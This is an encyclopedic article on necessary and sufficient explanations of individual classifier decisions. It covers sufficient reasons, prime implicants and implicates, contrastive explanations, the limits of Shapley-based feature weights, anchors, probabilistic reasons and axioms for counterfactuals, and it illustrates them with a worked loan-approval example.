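# Necessary and Sufficient Explanations of Classifier Decisions

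## What keeps a decision in place and what would change it

Necessary and sufficient explanations are two ways to explain a single decision of a classifier, a procedure that uses a case's description to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes. A sufficient explanation is a set of facts about the case that would produce the decision whatever else were true of it. A necessary explanation, in one common sense, is a set of facts that would have to change for the decision to be different. Both apply to any classifier, from a bank's written rule to a neural network.

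The basic vocabulary comes from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020). The input variables of a classifier are its features. An instance gives a value to every feature, and the decision is the classifier's output on that instance. A classifier in this sense is a function from instances to decisions. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) point out that this also covers programs that calculate a probability and compare it with a threshold. Such a program gives a yes or a no for every possible instance, and one can study those answers without looking at the probabilities.

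Suppose a lender records four features of each applicant: residence, income, job and repayment history. The lender approves an applicant if and only if the applicant is a resident, has a high income, and has a permanent job or a clean repayment history (or both). Job has three possible values and the other features have two each, so there are 24 possible instances, four of which lead to approval. The applicant in the right-hand column below is not one of these four, so the lender refuses the loan.

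| Feature | Possible values | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Residence | resident, non-resident | resident |
| Income | high, low | low |
| Job | none, part-time, permanent | none |
| Repayment history | clean, flawed | flawed |

### Two answers to one refusal

The applicant's low income is enough to explain the refusal, because the lender would refuse a low-income applicant whatever the values of the other three features. The applicant's lack of a job and flawed history are together also enough, because the lender refuses anyone with both, whatever their income. Neither the lack of a job nor the flawed history is enough alone, because a resident with a high income and no job gets the loan if their history is clean, and a resident with a high income and a flawed history gets it if their job is permanent.

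The applicant may instead want to know what would have led to approval. No single change would have been enough. With a higher income, the applicant would still have no job and a flawed history, and with a better job or a clean history, the income would still be low. A high income with either a clean history or a permanent job would have been enough, but a part-time job would not have helped. A flip is a change of feature values that changes the classifier's decision.

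The two answers are easy to confuse, and in the example either one alone could mislead the applicant. A raise alone would not bring approval, but an applicant who hears only that low income was enough for refusal will naturally conclude that it would. Low income was enough for refusal by itself, which an applicant may not realize after hearing only that a high income and a clean history would have brought approval. That applicant may think the lender refused because of the two shortcomings in combination.

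*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) matches two kinds of explanation to the two questions in its title. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, answers "why?" with a set of feature values that was enough for the decision, none of them superfluous. A contrastive explanation answers "why not?" with a set of features whose change can flip the decision, again with none superfluous. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) uses the same pairing.

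### Conditions, minimality and scope

In ordinary logic, A is sufficient for B if B holds whenever A does, and necessary for B if B never holds without A. So A is sufficient for B exactly when B is necessary for A. A condition can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of birth within the sound of Bow Bells, which traditionally defines a Cockney. Under the lender's rule, everyone with a low income is refused, and so are non-residents with high incomes. High income is therefore necessary but not sufficient for approval, and low income is sufficient but not necessary for refusal.

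Those are statements about all 24 instances, whereas an explanation of a decision concerns one. Being non-resident is sufficient for refusal, but it cannot explain why the lender refused a resident. A sufficient explanation therefore uses only conditions that the applicant meets. "Necessary" is harder to apply to a single decision. Low income was not necessary for this refusal in the sense that a higher income alone would have reversed it, but it was necessary in the sense that every possible reversal includes a higher income. Writers in this field use the word in both senses, and in others.

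We also need a rule to exclude superfluous facts. "Resident, low income and no job" guarantees refusal, but two of the three facts are unnecessary because low income alone guarantees it. The usual requirement is that an explanation be subset-minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. This is weaker than being smallest, which means that no other valid set has fewer features. "Low income" and "no job and a flawed history" are both subset-minimal, but only "low income" is smallest. Shih and colleagues give a similar case in which a classifier admits a university applicant who has work experience, is a first-time applicant, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. Work experience and good grades are enough for admission, and no smaller set is. Being a first-time applicant and passing the exam are also enough when combined with either work experience or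 good grades. Both of these three-feature sets are subset-minimal, though neither is smallest. The paper informally describes an explanation as the "smallest" set of features, but its formal definition requires only subset-minimality.

The gap widens in larger models. Shih and colleagues also examined a classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes. For one congressman it correctly labelled a Republican, they found 30 subset-minimal sets of votes that were enough for the label. Two of the 30 had the smallest size, nine votes.

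Explaining one decision is a different task from explaining a model. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) describe techniques that explain an opaque model by replacing it with readable if-then rules that approximate it. They note that in many credit-scoring applications, regulators require banks to use models that people can understand as a whole. The lender's rule is already readable, and residence is important in it, but residence has no part in either explanation of this refusal because the applicant meets the residence requirement.

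Fernández-Loría and colleagues distinguish the causes of a system's decision from the causes of events in the world, such as default. Their explanations concern only the decision. Low income guarantees refusal because of the lender's rule, and it would still do so if low earners repaid more reliably than anyone else. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, however little it has to do with trustworthiness. Advice on how to get approved therefore may not help an applicant become a safer borrower.

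### Where the two questions came from

Philosophers studied the contrast between what happened and what might have happened well before computer scientists did. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that explaining an event means giving its causes. But an event has many causes, and people disagree about which of them explain it. Lipton's later paper *Making a Difference* discusses a famine in India that a peasant blames on drought and a World Health Organization official blames on the government's failure to stock food. On Lipton's account, the two are making different comparisons. Drought may explain why the famine happened that year rather than another, and the lack of stored food may explain why it happened in India rather than in another country. Lipton proposes that we explain why an event happened rather than the foil, the event that did not happen, by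 finding a cause in the actual case that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

The same is true of the loan example. One resident the lender approved has a high income, no job and a clean history, and the applicant differs from that resident in income and history. Another approved resident has a high income, a permanent job and a flawed history, and here the applicant differs in income and job. These two sets of differences are the two contrastive explanations already found.

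Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this literature to computer scientists in a survey that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. Its best-known conclusion is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. Such questions need shorter answers. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", one can point to the six legs, while a full explanation of the label "beetle" would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers. Miller also cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who disagree. They hold that some why-questions have no hidden alternative, and that people ask them out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. If they are right, an applicant who asks "why?" may want to know what was enough for the decision, without having a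 particular comparison in mind.

Wachter and colleagues applied the contrastive idea to data protection. They proposed that people subject to automated decisions receive counterfactual explanations, which state new feature values that would have produced a different decision. In their example, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have secured it. Such explanations are meant to help the person understand the decision, give grounds for contesting it, and show what to change to get a better result later. The company can provide them without revealing how its model works. The example also says that the loan was refused "because" the income was £30,000. The comparison with £45,000 shows that income mattered given everything else about this person, but it doesn't show that an income of £30,000 is sufficient for refusal. Somebody else with the same income and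 a better record might have got the loan.

Research on sufficient explanations came from logic. Shih and colleagues asked which features, if held fixed, would keep the decision the same however the others changed. They recognised the answer as a prime implicant, an old concept from the study of Boolean functions, so they could adapt existing algorithms to find it. For two years this research seemed mostly unrelated to research on counterfactual explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues then proved that the complete list of either kind of explanation for a decision determines the complete list of the other.

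### Why feature weights settle neither question

The most popular way to explain a model's output is to give every feature a number for its importance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this practice from searching for a set of features sufficient to preserve or change the output. Much of the practice is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. SHAP, the best-known tool of this type, estimates these averages.

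Fernández-Loría and colleagues object that weights usually describe a model's score, and a feature can change the score a great deal without affecting the decision. They construct a rule with three features in which the third has the largest weight, 10 compared with 6 for each of the others. Removing the third feature can never change the decision, because it only raises the score further above a threshold that the other two have already passed.

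One could answer by computing the weights for the decision itself, but the second objection is that this does not help enough, as the loan example shows. A set of features has the value 1 if the applicant's values for them guarantee refusal, and 0 otherwise. Residence never makes a difference, so only the six possible orders of income, job and history matter. In the four orders where income comes first or second, adding income raises the value from 0 to 1. In the other two, income comes last and the value has already risen with the second feature, which is job in one order and history in the other. The weights are therefore 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for job and history.

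Suppose that a rival lender approves any resident who has either a high income or both a permanent job and a clean history. The rival refuses the same applicant. The value jumps when income is added second or third, which again happens in four of the six orders, and job and history account for one order each. The weights are therefore the same for both lenders, even though nearly everything the applicant might want to know is different.

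| | The lender | The rival lender |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | income 2/3, job 1/6, history 1/6 | income 2/3, job 1/6, history 1/6 |
| Enough for refusal | low income; or no job with flawed history | low income with no job; or low income with flawed history |
| Would bring approval | high income with clean history; or high income with permanent job | high income; or permanent job with clean history |

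A raise alone secures the loan at the rival lender but doesn't change the decision at the original one, and the weights are the same for both. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reach the same result with three rules that share the weights 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Under one rule, removing the feature with weight 0 reverses the decision. They attribute this to the averaging, which merges many possible explanations into a single list. They say this is not a criticism of SHAP, which was designed to explain predictions.

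*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) is more critical. It gives a model in which the value of one feature guarantees the output by itself. The exact Shapley calculation that SHAP approximates gives that feature a weight of 0, because its positive and negative contributions cancel, and gives a weight of −0.5 to a feature that appears in no sufficient reason. The paper proposes running the calculation on the 0-or-1 values used above for the two lenders instead. This is an improvement, because a feature then gets a weight of 0 exactly when it belongs to no sufficient reason, but the two lenders still get the same weights.

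*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* describes a simpler score, the share of all sufficient reasons in which a feature appears. This score does distinguish the two lenders. But for the original lender, it gives income, job and history one half each, even though low income was enough by itself and neither of the others was.

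## Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is enough for a decision and contains nothing superfluous. To state this exactly, write f for the classifier, x for the instance and S for a set of features. The values that x gives to the features in S guarantee the decision if:

> for every instance z, if zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the decision on x if every instance that agrees with x on the features in S gets the same decision as x, and no smaller set inside S meets this condition.

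To check that a set is subset-minimal, it is enough to try dropping each feature on its own. This works because the guarantee is monotonic, which means that adding features to a set never breaks it. Every instance that agrees with x on the larger set also agrees with it on the smaller one. So if the guarantee held after dropping two features, it would also hold after dropping either one alone.

### The loan applicant's two reasons

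The loan applicant is a resident with a low income, no job and a flawed repayment history. Four features form 16 possible sets, counting the empty one. The eight sets that include income all guarantee refusal, since the lender refuses everyone with a low income. So do two of the others: job with history, and job with history and residence. The remaining six do not. Of the ten sets that guarantee refusal, only two have no smaller such set inside them, and these are the applicant's sufficient reasons:

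- {income low}
- {job none, history flawed}

Removing income from the first set leaves the empty set, which would guarantee refusal only if the lender refused everyone. Neither value in the second set is enough alone, because the lender approves some people with no job and some with flawed histories.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the usual way for a program to find a sufficient reason. The program starts with all the instance's values and removes them one at a time, restoring a value only if the decision could change without it. The result depends on the order of removal. The program ends with {job none, history flawed} if it tries to remove income before job and history, and with {income low} otherwise.

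The procedure always ends with some set, so every decision has at least one sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth also prove that two instances that share a sufficient reason must get the same decision. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, point out that popular heuristic tools lack this property. Such a tool can produce an explanation that fits both an approved loan application and a declined one, which they argue gives no insight into why the bank declined the second.

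### Prime implicants

The same definition has an older form in logic. The lender's conditions for refusal make up a formula:

> non-resident OR income low OR (job not permanent AND history flawed)

An implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that together make the formula true. For example, "resident, low income and no job" is an implicant of the refusal formula. A prime implicant is one that stops being an implicant if any of its conditions is removed. If each condition names a single value, the refusal formula has four prime implicants: non-resident; low income; no job and a flawed history; and a part-time job and a flawed history. A sufficient reason is a prime implicant that is true of the instance. The applicant has two, which are low income, and no job and a flawed history.

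*On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2021) treats a set of conditions as a description of a population. Fewer conditions describe a larger population, so a sufficient reason describes a population that is as large as possible while all its members get the same decision. "Low income" describes 12 of the 24 possible instances, and "no job and a flawed history" describes four. People with flawed histories are not such a population, because the lender approves only some of them.

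A reason can be too narrow when each condition names a single value. A part-time job would not help the applicant, but the second reason mentions having no job, which might suggest that it would. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) therefore also defines general sufficient reasons, whose conditions can list several values. The applicant's second reason then becomes "no job or a part-time job, and a flawed history".

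Allowing wider conditions matters more for numeric features. Darwiche gives the example of a classifier that uses age and body mass index (BMI), with cut-offs at ages 18 and 40 and at BMIs of 25, 27 and 30. For a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the only ordinary sufficient reason is an age of at least 40 with a BMI between 27 and 30, which just repeats the person's two brackets. With wider conditions, there are two justifications: an age of at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or an age of at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) gets a similar result by finding an ordinary sufficient reason and then widening each value as far as possible while still guaranteeing the decision.

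### The complete reason

The complete reason for a decision joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". For the loan applicant it is:

> income low OR (job none AND history flawed)

A decision can have many sufficient reasons but only one complete reason, though it can be written as different equivalent formulas. The complete reason for this applicant's refusal is true of 14 of the 24 instances. The lender also refuses six others, such as a non-resident with a high income, a permanent job and a clean history, but on grounds that do not apply to this applicant.

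The complete reason contains information that neither sufficient reason has on its own. For example, it shows that a raise alone would not bring approval, because its second part stays true when income changes. In Darwiche and Hirth's phrasing, the lender would refuse the applicant even if their income were high, because they have no job and a flawed history. Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason, so by their standard it is wrong to say that the lender refused the original applicant because of low income. In everyday speech, people often name one of several sufficient causes.

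Darwiche and Hirth's main example is a university admissions classifier with five features. It admits first-time applicants who passed the entrance exam and have good grades or work experience. It admits repeat applicants who passed the exam and come from a rich hometown. It also admits anyone with good grades, work experience and a rich hometown, even if they failed the exam. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, retell the example with an applicant called Luna, who has applied before, passed the exam, and has good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. The classifier admits her, and there are four sufficient reasons:

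- passed the exam, good grades, rich hometown
- passed the exam, work experience, rich hometown
- good grades, work experience, rich hometown
- passed the exam, repeat applicant, rich hometown

All four sufficient reasons for Luna's admission include her rich hometown. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, which should play no part in the decision, could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. If hometown is protected, Luna's admission is therefore biased. The classifier would have rejected her if she came from somewhere poorer.

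One sufficient reason is not enough to establish this. Robin, another applicant, differs from Luna only in being a first-time applicant, and has five sufficient reasons for admission. Robin's admission is not biased, because two of the five do not include the rich hometown. The other three do, which shows that the classifier makes biased decisions about other people. If the university told Robin only about the exam, the good grades and the first application, Robin would have no sign of those biased decisions.

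### Hard cases

The loan applicant's two sufficient reasons share no features. Two employees of the lender could explain the same refusal correctly, one citing only income and the other only job and history. A lender that preferred not to discuss its treatment of unemployed people could always cite income. Giving the complete reason would remove this choice, but the complete reason can be very long. The congressman in Shih and colleagues' voting example had 30 sufficient reasons for a single label.

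A decision can also have a single sufficient reason that includes every feature. Darwiche and Hirth give an example of a classifier with three yes-or-no features. Its decision is positive when the third feature is present and the first two are both present or both absent. If an instance has all three, changing any one of them flips the decision, so the only sufficient reason is the entire instance. Izza and colleagues consider size the most visible drawback of sufficient reasons, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that they often contain more than people can keep in mind.

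Very short reasons can be unhelpful too. Darwiche describes a neural network that labels 256-pixel images as the digit 0 or 1. For one image of a 0, three white pixels are a sufficient reason, so the network labels every image with those three white pixels as a 0. Almost none of these images look like digits.

Unrealistic combinations can also make a reason longer. Suppose that nobody without a job had a high income. Among real people, the lack of a job would guarantee refusal by itself. The definition would still require the reason to include the flawed history, because an imaginary applicant with a high income, no job and a clean history would be accepted. *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) changes the definition to account for combinations that cannot occur.

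Sufficient reasons have another limit when a classifier calculates a score or probability before deciding. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* points out that a sufficient reason guarantees only the class, so the same reason may cover both people the classifier barely refused and people it refused by a wide margin.

### Allowing some exceptions

Much of the trouble with long reasons comes from the words "for every instance". A single exception, however unlikely, is enough to force another feature into the set. The main repair is to draw z at random and require only that the decision stay the same with probability at least δ, a threshold between 0 and 1:

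> Pr( f(z) = f(x) | zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S ) ≥ δ

The vertical bar means "given that". A set that meets this condition is δ-sufficient, and when every instance has some chance of being drawn, δ = 1 is the same as the original guarantee. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) calculates the probability as the share of all instances agreeing with x on S that get the same decision as x. For the loan applicant, the counts are as follows.

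| Features held fixed | Matching instances | Refused | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 20 | 0.83 |
| residence | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |
| job | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| history | 12 | 11 | 0.92 |
| income | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| residence and history | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| job and history | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With δ = 0.9, a flawed history is sufficient by itself, so the applicant's second reason shrinks from two features to one. With δ = 0.8, even the empty set is sufficient, because the lender refuses 20 of the 24 possible instances. The applicant would get an explanation that lists no features. A threshold is therefore useful only if it is higher than the overall probability of the decision.

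The probabilities also depend on how one draws z. The table treats all 24 instances as equally likely. If instead half of the applicants with flawed histories were residents with high incomes and permanent jobs, the probability for a flawed history would fall from 0.92 to 0.5, because the lender approves all of these applicants and refuses everyone else with a flawed history.

The repair removes the property that Izza and colleagues found missing from heuristic tools. A flawed history now counts as an explanation of refusal even though some approved applicants have one too. Izza and colleagues' own probabilistic reasons face the same objection whenever δ is below 1 and exceptions exist, but they guarantee a limit on how common the exceptions are, given the assumed probabilities.

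### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a practical method of this kind before the logical research on δ-sufficient reasons. The method explains a decision with an if-then rule that is true of the instance. It generates random variations of the instance and, among those that satisfy the rule, measures the share that get the same decision. This share is the rule's precision, and the rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a chosen threshold, which the paper sets at 0.95. The rule's coverage is the share of all the variations that satisfy it. If several rules are precise enough, the method prefers the one with the most coverage.

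The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model, but it has to estimate precision from samples. The basic search starts with an empty rule and goes through these steps:

1. List every rule that adds one more condition to the current rule.
2. Sample variations that satisfy the candidate rules and run the classifier on them. Most of the samples go to the current leader and its most promising rival, until it is clear which is more precise.
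3. Keep the winner, and sample further if it is still unclear whether its precision reaches the threshold.
4. Stop if it does, and otherwise return to the first step.

If all 24 instances are equally likely and the estimates are accurate, the search for the loan applicant ends after one round. It compares the four single-feature rules, whose precisions are in the table above, and selects low income, which has a precision of 1 and a coverage of one half. It therefore doesn't find the applicant's other sufficient reason, whose coverage is one sixth.

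For data in tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the rule's conditions fixed and take all the other values together from a row in a validation dataset. This preserves real combinations among the other features, though these may still be unrealistic alongside the fixed values. They tested the method on a model that predicts whether Lending Club loans will turn out badly. One anchor for a bad loan was a FICO score, a common US credit score, of 649 or less. An anchor for a good loan combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan of between $5,400 and $10,000. They conclude that very low or very high scores are enough for the prediction, and that the model also uses the loan amount for scores in between.

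*On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2022) treats anchors as approximations of sufficient reasons. An approximation is optimistic if it leaves out part of a sufficient reason, and pessimistic if it contains a whole sufficient reason plus something else. "Flawed history" would be an optimistic explanation of the loan refusal.

### When another fact lowers the probability

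In the table for the loan applicant, fixing only history gives a refusal probability of 0.92, and fixing residence as well lowers it to 0.83. Residence counts in the applicant's favor because the lender approves only residents. Fixing another feature can therefore lower a probability, though it can never weaken a strict guarantee. Because the probability is not monotone, trying to drop features one at a time no longer proves that a set is subset-minimal.

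Arenas and colleagues show this with a classifier that takes three yes-or-no features. It returns a negative decision when exactly two features are present and a positive decision otherwise. The instance has all three, so the classifier returns a positive decision.

| Features held fixed | Matching instances | Positive | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| any one | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
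| any two | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let δ be 5/8. The full set of three features passes, but dropping any one feature lowers the probability to 1/2. A program that drops features one at a time therefore stops immediately and returns all three, although the empty set also passes.

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) uses the term "locally minimal" for sets like this, from which no single feature can be removed. In experiments on decision trees and several other kinds of classifier, Izza and colleagues found that locally minimal sets were usually subset-minimal too, so the simple procedure often works. But Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a subset-minimal δ-sufficient set for a decision tree, even though finding an ordinary sufficient reason for a tree is easy.

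The problem disappears when the probability is averaged over all instances. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that this average never falls when another feature is fixed. At the lender, two randomly chosen instances get the same decision with probability 0.72, which rises to 0.78 if they have the same residence status. Fixing residence makes the decision less predictable for residents but certain for non-residents, and the second effect is larger. But the average describes how much residence reveals about the lender's decisions in general, and for this applicant, adding residence to the explanation still lowers the probability of refusal.

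## Contrastive explanations and the meanings of "necessary"

A contrastive explanation answers "why not?" with a set of features whose change can flip the decision. With f again standing for the classifier and x for the instance, changing a set S of features can flip the decision if:

> there is an instance z such that zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i outside S, and f(z) ≠ f(x)

S is a contrastive explanation if it meets this condition and no smaller subset of S does. The instance z is a witness because it shows that the flip is possible. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) uses the term "weak contrastive explanation" for any set that meets the condition, minimal or not.

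A contrastive explanation S needs only one witness, an instance that differs from x only on S and gets a different decision, whereas a sufficient reason S has to hold for every instance that agrees with x on S. So changing the features in S can flip the decision exactly when the values of all the other features do not guarantee that decision. A witness for S is also a witness for any larger set that contains S, so to check that S is subset-minimal, it is again enough to try dropping each feature on its own.

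Six of the loan applicant's 16 sets of features can flip the refusal, namely those that contain income and at least one of job and history. Of these six, only {income, job} and {income, history} contain no smaller set that can flip it. Their witnesses are the two approved residents compared with the applicant earlier.

Every feature in a contrastive explanation has to change. If a witness for {income, job} still had no job, then income alone could flip the decision and the set would not be minimal. But the explanation does not show which new values would flip the decision. With a high income, a permanent job brings approval but a part-time job does not, and {income, job} does not show which job is needed.

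### Necessary reasons as prime implicates

One can read contrastive explanations off the complete reason, which for the applicant is "income low OR (job none AND history flawed)". The same formula can also take this form:

> (income low OR job none) AND (income low OR history flawed)

Each bracket is an implicate of the complete reason, meaning that at least one of its alternatives is true whenever the complete reason is true. A prime implicate stops being an implicate if any of its alternatives is removed. For example, "income low" is not an implicate by itself, because the complete reason is also true of someone with a high income, no job and a flawed history.

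The two brackets contain the same features as the applicant's two contrastive explanations. Darwiche and Ji prove that this always holds, and they call the prime implicates of the complete reason "necessary reasons" for the decision. The name makes sense because the complete reason is true only if every bracket is true. It becomes false only if at least one bracket does, which requires changing every value listed in that bracket.

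The proof uses the fact that the complete reason is true of exactly those instances that share enough values with the applicant to guarantee refusal. Someone who differs from the applicant in both income and job can share only residence and history. If those two values guarantee refusal, the complete reason is true of some people who have neither a low income nor the applicant's lack of a job, so the first bracket is not an implicate. If they do not guarantee refusal, the first bracket is an implicate. This is also exactly the case in which changing {income, job} can flip the decision.

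### Three meanings of "necessary"

Darwiche and Hirth had earlier used "necessary" differently, calling a value necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason for the decision. A feature with such a value is a necessary feature, such as Luna's rich hometown in the university admissions example. The loan applicant has no necessary feature, because the two sufficient reasons do not overlap. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) contrasts necessity with relevancy, which requires only that a feature appear in at least one sufficient reason. Income, job and history are relevant to the refusal, but residence is not. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explanations, still defines necessary features in essentially the same way as Darwiche and Hirth.

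Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a feature is necessary exactly when it forms a contrastive explanation on its own. They used this to examine a model that distinguishes real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. For one real image of a 6, changing any one of several pixels near the edge could flip the label to "fake", so each of those pixels must be part of every sufficient reason for labelling the image as real. Some of the fakes had gray pixels at the edge, which were rare in real images, and the model had learned to rely on this defect.

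Calling a set of features "necessary" can mean that some way of changing their values flips the decision, or that every way does. Darwiche and Ji's necessary reasons need only meet the weaker condition. {income, history} also meets the stronger one, because income and history have two possible values each, so there is only one way to change both. {income, job} does not, because of the part-time job. If every feature has two values, all contrastive explanations meet both conditions.

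A necessary feature can fail the stronger condition. Suppose another resident has a high income, a part-time job and a flawed history. The lender refuses this person too, and the only sufficient reason is the part-time job with the flawed history, so job is a necessary feature. The lender would approve this person if they had a permanent job, but would still refuse them if they had no job.

Changes can also cancel each other out. In Darwiche and Hirth's example with three yes-or-no features, all three are necessary for the instance that has them all, because changing any one flips the decision. Changing the first two together does not flip it, because the classifier requires only that these two match each other, whether both are present or both absent. So a set of features that is certain to flip the decision when changed may no longer be certain to once another feature is added, but a set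 that can flip the decision still can after any addition.

Darwiche and Hirth also used the phrase "necessary reason" in their 2020 paper, but to mean a decision's sufficient reason when it has only one. The applicant with the part-time job has a necessary reason in this sense, and the original applicant has none. Two years later, Darwiche and Ji used the same phrase for contrastive explanations, of which the original applicant has two.

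### When the decision stands for a different reason

Darwiche and Ji recognize that changing a necessary reason may leave the decision as it was. Their example is a university applicant who has an SAT score (a US admissions test) below 1450 and a medium grade point average (GPA), and who failed both the essay and the interview. The classifier rejects the applicant, and there are three necessary reasons:

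- failed interview
- SAT below 1450, failed essay
- medium GPA, failed essay

GPA can be low, medium or high. If the applicant's GPA changed to high and their essay to passed, the classifier would admit them. If their GPA changed to low and their essay to passed, it would still reject them, even though both values in the third necessary reason would have changed.

They reply that the second rejection has a different justification. They call two instances congruent if the values they share are enough to guarantee the same decision for both. The original applicant and the one with the low GPA are not congruent, because they share only the low SAT score and the failed interview, which a high GPA and a passed essay would overcome. In general, changing every value in a necessary reason either flips the decision or removes its original justification. At the lender, someone with a high income and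 a part-time job shares only residence and a flawed history with the original applicant. Those two values do not guarantee refusal, so this person's refusal also counts as having a different justification.

This defense of the word "necessary" depends on treating each value as a separate ground. An employee of the lender could reasonably say that both people were refused for the same reason, a flawed history without a permanent job. Darwiche's general sufficient reasons support this view because they can list several values, and "no job or a part-time job, and a flawed history" covers both refusals. The two university rejections also share a ground, a low SAT score and a failed interview without a high GPA. Being refused on new grounds also doesn't help an applicant who wants a loan.

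*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) closes the gap by letting necessary reasons list several values too. Any violation of a general necessary reason is guaranteed to flip the decision. For the loan applicant, "income low OR job none" becomes "income low OR job none or part-time". The applicant can violate this only by having a high income and a permanent job, which leads to approval.

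The paper's own example is a patient called Susan, who is at least 55, is overweight and has blood type A. A classifier decides that she is susceptible to a disease. One necessary reason for the decision is her weight together with her blood type. Weight has two other values and blood type has three, so there are six ways to change both, but only three flip the decision. Two general necessary reasons cover these three cases. One is violated by blood type O with any weight other than overweight, and the other by normal weight with blood type AB or O. The paper also describes a second classifier that makes the same decision about Susan and has the same ordinary necessary reasons but different general ones, so the ordinary reasons would not reveal that the two classifiers require different changes to flip the decision.

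### Axioms for necessary and sufficient counterfactuals

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, approach the problem from the other direction. They first list properties that one might want from any method that explains how a decision could have been different, and then work out which kinds of explanation have them. An explanation here is a set of feature values. There are nine axioms:

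- **Success:** every decision gets at least one explanation.
- **Non-Triviality:** no explanation is empty.
- **Equivalence:** instances with the same decision get the same explanations.
- **Feasibility:** an explanation contains only values that the instance has.
- **Coreness:** an explanation contains only values shared by all instances with that decision.
- **Sceptical Validity:** changing all the values in the explanation, and nothing else, always flips the decision.
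- **Novelty:** an explanation contains only values that the instance does not have.
- **Strong Validity:** every instance with the values in the explanation gets a different decision from the original one.
- **Weak Validity:** giving the instance the values in the explanation flips its decision.

No method can satisfy all nine properties. Amgoud and Cooper's impossibility theorem lists seven combinations that conflict, one of which is Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity. If a method names only values that the instance has, and changing them must always flip the decision, the method will sometimes return no explanation.

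They illustrate this with a classifier that decides where to take a friend. On hot days it chooses the beach. It chooses the mountain if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. The instance they call x3 is a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, so the decision is the cinema. There are only three sets of values to try changing:

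| Values changed | A change that flips the decision | A change that does not |
|---|---|---|
| freezing | hot (beach) | mild |
| reading | skiing (mountain) | climbing |
| both | hot and climbing (beach) | mild and skiing |

None of the three sets guarantees a flip, so x3 has no necessary reason in the strong sense. It has two contrastive explanations, the temperature and the activity. It also has general necessary reasons in Ji and Darwiche's sense, such as "freezing or mild". The theorem does not rule these out, because they include values that the instance lacks and so violate Feasibility.

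Amgoud and Cooper then prove that certain axioms characterize five types of counterfactual. For example, a method satisfies Feasibility and Sceptical Validity if and only if everything it returns is a sceptical necessary reason. A sceptical explanation works in every relevant case, and a credulous one works in at least one. The last column of the table applies their definitions, which do not require minimality, to the loan applicant.

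| Type | Defining axioms | The loan applicant's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | none |
| Sceptical necessary | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | low income and flawed history; low income, no job and flawed history |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | resident, high income and clean history; resident, high income and permanent job; each of the four approved instances in full |
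| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, Strong Validity | none |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, Weak Validity | high income and permanent job; high income and clean history, either alone or with a part-time or permanent job |

Global necessary reasons concern a whole class of decisions. The applicant has none because no value is common to everyone the lender refuses. An approved applicant would have some, since everyone the lender approves is a resident with a high income. The applicant also has no sceptical sufficient reason, because such a reason can include only values that differ from the applicant's own. Any set of values that guarantees approval must include residence, and the applicant is already a resident.

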